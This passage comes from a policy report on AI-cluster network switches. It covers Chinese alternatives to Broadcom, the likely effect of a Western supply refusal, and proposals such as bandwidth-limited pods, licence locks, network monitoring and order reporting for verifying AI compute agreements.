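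China Mobile leads a design called OISA, which connects 128 accelerators through eight 51.2 Tb/s switch chips. Its stated bandwidth of 800 GB/s per accelerator must count both directions, because 128 accelerators sending 400 GB/s each use the full capacity of eight such chips. Sixteen 25.6 Tb/s chips could replace them without an extra layer of switches if each had 128 ports of 200 Gb/s. Centec helped write the OISA standard and hopes to supply its next chip for the design.

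ZTE's OEX design puts 128 GPUs in a rack and can link racks into a system of up to 16,000 GPUs, according to 环球网's *中兴通讯亮相2026移动云大会,以全栈智算赋能中国移动Token经营* (2026). Tencent's ETH-X and ByteDance's EthLink both use Ethernet for scale-up. It is unclear whose switch chips these three systems use. Companies that use Ethernet can start with Broadcom's chips and change to others later.

In July 2026, China displayed Sugon's Dawning 8000, which it calls its first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 accelerators, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). The label "domestically produced" may be less accurate for some of the network chips than for the accelerators and racks.

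### Government pressure to buy Chinese

Beijing relies more on informal instructions than on published bans. After its survey, SASAC may tell state-run data centres to use fewer Broadcom switches, under a campaign called "domestic chips for domestic use", Reuters reported. Broadcom would find such guidance hard to challenge because there would be no public rule to appeal against. SASAC could also relax the guidance if Chinese suppliers could not meet the data centres' needs.

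State companies also shape the market through their orders. China Telecom's November 2026 tender for supernode clusters covers about 5,248 servers, according to Global Times' *Can China's chips power its AI boom?* (2026). Orders of that size give a new supplier revenue and a chance to find faults in real use. The state also invests in Centec. Companies in the state-owned China Electronics group hold about 30% of it, and the national chip investment fund held nearly 15% at the end of 2025.

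This policy would gradually weaken an American threat to withhold switches. It may also leave China's state data centres with slower networks than those of private companies that can still buy from Broadcom.

### How long a refusal would bind

If Western makers stopped selling in late 2026, existing clusters would keep running and companies could draw on their stocks of chips, but new projects would suffer at once. Centec's first customers took more than a year to design products around its chips, and a builder that now relies on Broadcom would face a similar delay. Alibaba and China Mobile have already done some of this design work, so they would lose less time.

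The global shortage has given Chinese buyers a mild version of this test. Galaxy estimates that Broadcom takes more than a year to deliver outside its home market, and 中财网's *盛科通信高端芯片放量 AI算力网络加速国产替代* (2026) links slow deliveries and rising prices to new demand for Centec's chips. Buyers who must wait a year for Broadcom's chips lose little time by preparing a Chinese alternative.

Centec showed a 51.2 Tb/s prototype in July 2026, and its next chip could launch by the end of the year. If customers again need more than a year to design products, wide use would begin in 2028. By then Broadcom should be selling Tomahawk 7, so China could still be two generations behind. But 51.2 Tb/s chips can connect 32,768 accelerators using two layers of switches and four parallel networks, or 131,072 using eight networks. A refusal would therefore probably delay clusters of about 16,000 accelerators by one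 to two years, and make much larger ones slower and more expensive until about 2028.

Limited manufacturing capacity could prolong those delays. A three-layer network of 25.6 Tb/s chips needs one chip for every 6.4 accelerators, and the scale-up network needs another for every four to eight. Together, the two networks need 28 to 41 switch chips for every 100 accelerators. If Chinese foundries had to make these on the same advanced lines as the accelerators, each switch chip would use capacity that could have made accelerators. Limits on China's access to chipmaking equipment could then keep a refusal effective for longer than Centec's design schedule suggests.

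## Proposals to give switch makers a governance duty

No government appears to require switch makers to limit or report AI clusters, but researchers have proposed several rules that could involve them. Most of these proposals start with accelerators and treat switches as one of several places where a rule could apply.

Ansari compares 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and rates how close each is to practical use. Ansari rates networking limits inside the accelerators as speculative, because no clear way to build them exists yet. Limits that outside equipment places on cluster size are rated near-term, because they need engineering work but no fundamental research. Switches are part of that outside equipment, so the more practical version involves switch makers. Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work, not on trials.

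A switch maker can refuse a sale, sell a reduced product, lock a device after delivery, or record and report. The proposals would use these powers as follows:

| Proposal | What a switch maker would do | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pods | Sell switches with fast ports inside a group of accelerators and slow links out of it | Reduced product |
| Adjustable caps and lists of permitted devices | Add firmware that checks identities and accepts changes only from an authority | Lock |
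| Remote permission | Build chips that stop working without a current licence | Lock |
| Monitoring between accelerators | Make room for monitoring devices and let inspectors examine the switch | Recording and reporting |
| Monitoring at the edge of a site | Nothing, unless it also builds the monitoring device | Recording and reporting, by others |
| Reports of large orders | Send sales and delivery records to an agency | Recording and reporting |
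| Security certificates for exports | Withhold uncertified switches from some buyers | Refusal |

### Pods with slow links to the outside

In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed the "fixed set", or pod, a group of accelerators that can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything else. Ansari mentions a limit of 1 GB/s for communication outside the pod, which is 1% of what an 800 Gb/s port carries. The limit came from a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security.

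*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives 128 accelerators as an example pod size. Special network equipment would enforce the limit, and inspectors and security cameras would check that nobody had changed it. This would not require new accelerators or access to the developer's code. The report says this might be one of the most effective methods if governments needed to verify an agreement soon.

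The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would similarly allow limits on bandwidth and delay between accelerators, to separate permitted use of finished models from prohibited training.

The effect depends on whether the limit applies to each accelerator or to the whole pod. Suppose each pod of 128 accelerators holds a copy of Llama 3.1 405B. At two bytes per value, the gradient is 810 gigabytes, and a ring exchange among many pods requires each pod to send about twice that. If every accelerator can send 1 GB/s out of the pod, the exchange takes about 13 seconds. If the whole pod can send only 1 GB/s, it takes 27 minutes. On a cluster the size of Meta's, the calculations in one training step take roughly six seconds. The per-accelerator limit would therefore slow training by a factor of two or three, and the per-pod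 limit would make it impractical.

A pod limited to 1 GB/s in total could still serve text. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a chatbot's output carries about 200 bytes of overhead per token. At that rate, 1 GB/s is enough for nearly 5 million tokens per second, probably more than 128 accelerators would produce with a large model. Loading a new 810-gigabyte model would take under 14 minutes. Images and video need more bandwidth, so the limit could hurt some permitted uses.

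New training methods could weaken the limit. Ansari cites research in which large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, which would cut the 27 minutes to an average of 16 seconds per step. Regulators would have to tighten the limit as methods improved, and each tightening would leave less room for permitted uses. Ansari found no quantitative study of which limit would stop the largest training runs while allowing other work.

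The switch maker's task would be fairly simple. It could sell a switch with physically slow external ports, which needs no lock, or an ordinary switch whose signed firmware limits the speed of those ports, which is a weaker restriction. Such a rule would also need to allow broken accelerators to be replaced, which is harder if the pod accepts only its original members.

### Lists of permitted devices

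A more flexible proposal would let a regulator raise or lower the limit on how many accelerators can be connected. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which every accelerator has a cryptographic identity. Before two accelerators exchange data, each checks that the other is on its list of partners. Only an authority such as a regulator could change the maximum number of partners.

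Switches are an awkward place to enforce such a cap because each one receives information only about the devices directly connected to it. In a two-layer network, an upper-layer switch connects only to other switches, so it can't count accelerators from its own ports. Management software often has a map of the whole cluster, but O'Gara and colleagues doubt that a government could rely on it, since the operator runs the software and large clusters combine products from several makers.

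One proposal is to encrypt all data that leaves an accelerator and give the keys only to permitted partners. A switch can forward encrypted data without reading it, so this design would give the accelerator's maker most of the control. Nvidia's H100 can encrypt data sent over PCIe but not over NVLink. Nvidia added NVLink encryption in its later Blackwell GPUs, so some of the necessary hardware now exists.

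Switch makers could still have a supporting role by building switches that keep a port inactive until the connected device proves its identity. That would require a common system of identities for accelerators, network cards and switches from different companies, and a secure way to update the list of identities when parts fail. O'Gara and colleagues describe both as open research questions. They also ask how to restrict AI training through network equipment without disrupting other work on the same equipment.

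### Permission that expires

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes requirements for all makers of AI-relevant hardware that operate in the United States or do business with its government. Hardware in a fast-connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. The governor would also receive data about the hardware's use. Aguirre does not say whether "AI-relevant hardware" includes switches, but a switch could help establish whether a device belongs to such a cluster.

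In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that every high-performance AI chip have a security module that would block the chip if its firmware was out of date or it lacked a required licence (CNAS, 2024).

Petrie (2025) proposes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* to spread the lock across thousands of small circuits. Each circuit generates a random number, and the authority signs a licence for that number. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which falls with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops doing its part of the chip's work. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

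The design should suit switch chips too. In Petrie's simplest example, one of these circuits sends a packet left or right according to the first bit of its address, and a switch chip consists largely of circuits that direct packets. But the design gets much of its strength from the number of chips an attacker would have to unlock, because Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. A scale-out network can need as few as one switch chip for every 43 accelerators, so an attacker with a fixed budget could spend about 43 times as much on unlocking each switch chip as on each accelerator, and the lock would have to be correspondingly stronger.

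According to the studies Ansari reviewed, no working version of such a lock exists for accelerators. None of these proposals includes a detailed design for switches.

### Monitoring devices on the network

Other researchers would check what a cluster does without limiting its speed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, describes network taps, which copy the data passing between accelerators. Inspectors would take random samples, rerun the corresponding calculations on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the results with what the operator declared.

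Baker and colleagues think taps on NVLink and NVSwitch would be very difficult, because the links are proprietary and carry terabytes per second. Taps on network cards, InfiniBand links or ordinary switches would be easier, since each link carries around 100 GB/s and the designs are more open and modular. But a tap outside the server or rack captures less of the work. For example, a tap outside a GB200 rack would miss the data that the 72 GPUs inside exchange with each other.

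The volume of data is also a problem. A 102.4 Tb/s switch chip at full load could fill a one-terabyte drive in less than a tenth of a second. Even a sample of one packet in 100,000 would produce about 11 terabytes a day per chip. Many switches can already copy a sample of packets to a monitoring port, but the operator controls that function. An inspector would therefore need a separate device or firmware that both sides had examined.

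Under this proposal, a switch maker would mainly have to provide access by documenting its interfaces, leaving space for the taps and helping inspectors check that the switch hides nothing. Methods for analyzing the captured data are less developed. Baker and colleagues say that using the data to show that a cluster ran only the declared program is an unsolved problem. The operator would also have to leave the data unencrypted or share the keys under strict conditions.

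*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is more optimistic about the overall goal. It judges that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Its scheme needs special verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked. It deliberately assumes that training spread over many sites will become almost as efficient as training at one. If that happens, limits on fast switches will lose much of their value, but monitoring could still work if it covered small sites as well as large ones.

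Cankaya and colleagues would put the monitoring device at the edge of the site, where data enters and leaves. The device computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspector can choose some hashes and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the operator can confirm that no secrets leave with the hashes.

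Random checks can make this practical. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding one, however much data the site handles.

The device is meant to make it infeasible to send the results of a secret training run out of the site undetected, though it would not stop the run itself. The scheme would also need guards or cameras to ensure that no other connection leaves the building. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. The scheme requires nothing from the makers of the cluster's switches, which is an advantage for a government that can't regulate them.

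### Reports of large orders

A duty to report orders would be easier to introduce, because builders already record what they sell and where they deliver it. Baker and colleagues list documents from data-centre suppliers as a supplementary way to find hidden AI sites. They do not design a reporting rule for switches, but existing policies offer some models. For example, *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* refers to a rule that required American exporters using one licence exception to report any single shipment of accelerators above a threshold.

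Executive Order 14110 used network speed to define which clusters owners had to report. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports and raising the network threshold from 100 Gb/s to 300 Gb/s, but it had not finished the rule when the Trump administration revoked the order. A rule for switches would put a similar duty on sellers, so officials could compare their reports with those of cluster owners.

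The threshold should depend on total switching capacity instead of the number of switch chips. An accelerator with an 800 Gb/s connection uses about 2.4 Tb/s of switching capacity in a two-layer network and 4 Tb/s in a three-layer one. If sellers had to report any buyer whose orders exceeded 10,000 Tb/s in 12 months, the threshold would equal about 98 of the newest chips, enough to connect roughly 4,200 accelerators in two layers. With older chips in three layers, the same capacity would connect 2,500. The ordinary data centre with 10,000 servers described earlier needs 33 of the newest chips, so it would stay well below the threshold.

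Large cloud companies would exceed the reporting threshold even when building ordinary data centres. That is acceptable for a reporting rule, since a report only gives officials a reason to ask questions. Officials would need the model, serial numbers, delivery address and final customer for each order, and the power to combine records from different sellers. The gaps are mostly legal: a law that creates the duty, an agency that receives the reports, and agreements with countries such as Canada and Taiwan, where important builders have their headquarters.

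### The American wiretap law

American law has put a duty on switch makers before. In 1994, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) because police feared that digital telephone switches would make court-ordered wiretaps impossible. The main duty falls on carriers, which must be able to isolate a suspect's calls and deliver them to the police. Equipment makers must supply the features carriers need to do this, within a reasonable time and at a reasonable charge. The government may not dictate the design of a switch. Industry groups can write the technical standards, and a company that follows them generally complies with the law.

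Congress also exempted carriers from modifying switches installed by the start of 1995, unless the government paid for the work or the carrier made a major upgrade. It authorised $500 million for these payments. The FBI spent much of the money on software licences from large switch makers, so that carriers could install the features without buying them.

Interception eventually became a normal feature of American networks, but it took about a decade and a lot of public money. Carriers originally had until October 1998 to comply, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) moved the deadline to June 2000 and gave many companies longer. In 2004, the Justice Department's inspector general published FBI estimates that carriers had activated the software on 10% to 20% of landline equipment, 50% of older mobile equipment and about 90% of newer mobile equipment. The FCC later extended the law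 to broadband providers and many internet telephone services, which had to comply by May 2007.

A law on AI clusters could use the same structure as CALEA. The operator would have to keep a cluster within a limit or provide records, and its suppliers would have to offer equipment that made this possible. This would solve one problem with open software, because an operator that installed its own version of SONiC would still have to comply. But CALEA depends on carriers cooperating with court orders, so it offers little guidance for dealing with a foreign government determined to build a secret cluster.

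In 2004 and 2005, unknown attackers used functions built for lawful interception in Ericsson switches at Vodafone Greece to tap more than 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. Vodafone had not bought the full interception product, but the switches' software already contained the underlying functions.

In 2024, American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several telecommunications companies. According to the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, the hackers copied some information subject to court-ordered requests from American law enforcement. The Wall Street Journal had reported that they reached systems the companies used for wiretaps.

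The Greek case shows that attackers can use an interception function directly. Salt Typhoon is weaker evidence that CALEA made the intrusion possible, because the hackers also exploited ordinary weaknesses in the carriers' networks. The hack does show that systems holding such sensitive information attract capable attackers. In January 2025, the FCC ruled that CALEA also required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access, but it withdrew the ruling that November.

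### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia makes a similar argument about accelerators. In May 2025, American legislators introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced AI chips to include a way to verify their location. On July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a backdoor, a hidden means of access. It cited the American proposals, along with claims that the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

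Nvidia responded on August 5 with a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber, who wrote that its GPUs had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that a permanent control in the hardware would give hackers and hostile governments a single point to attack. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to decrypt calls. Researchers found flaws in it, and the project failed. Reber had no objection to optional software that customers control, and in December 2025 Nvidia announced a monitoring service of that kind.

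Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position, since a mandatory control would make its products harder to sell in China. The security argument is still sound for a remote off-switch. Someone who stole the signing keys could approve forbidden clusters, and destroying the keys could eventually shut down permitted ones. Petrie acknowledges both dangers and proposes several backups, different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to issue a licence. Licences that lasted for days would leave time to repair a broken connection.

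Another reply is to let every side inspect the design. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes open-source mechanisms for accelerators, with rules that could change only through a multilateral process. That would address part of China's concern, but someone would still have to check that the finished chip matches the design, which is difficult. Switch makers that keep their software closed would have to publish much more than they do now.

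Supporters of locks also point out that they are already common. CNAS (2024) noted that iPhones use hardware features to block unauthorised applications and that Google uses others to check remotely whether chips in its data centres have been compromised. Companies can therefore run such systems at scale, but these examples don't show that foreign governments would accept one that the United States controlled.

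The objection applies more to some proposals than to others. A switch with slow external ports has no key to steal and no remote connection. Order reports don't involve the switch itself, although a leak of the records would reveal companies' plans. Monitoring devices could expose valuable data if someone compromised them, so the newer designs give inspectors only hashes.

### Other suppliers and old equipment

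Customers who dislike a built-in limit can look for a switch without one. NSA's interception of Cisco equipment gave foreign buyers an early reason to do so. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study finding that very strict export controls can backfire by speeding up a rival's development. Even a rule that covered every American designer would give Chinese designers a selling point. An agreement that included China would remove much of that advantage, but China would have to accept inspections.

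A government could instead reward buyers for accepting controls. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes letting buyers in some less trusted countries have more accelerators, up to about 1,700, if the additional ones carry a "High Security" certificate. CNAS also supports linking export licences to built-in security features. This would be harder with switches, because most buyers can already get them without a licence. The United States would have to restrict ordinary switches before it could offer certified ones as a concession.

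Old equipment would limit any rule that depends on new hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into accelerators would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. If switch chips took as long and work began at the end of 2026, the new switches would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, operators could keep using switches without the mechanism, and some would probably buy extra ones before the rule took effect.

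Governments could pay to modify old equipment, as the US did under CALEA, or require operators to declare it and accept inspections. Monitoring at the edge of a site would mostly avoid the problem of old equipment, since it works with whatever switches are inside. Sellers could also start reporting orders within a year or two of a new law, but these reports would miss earlier sales unless sellers also had to submit their past records.
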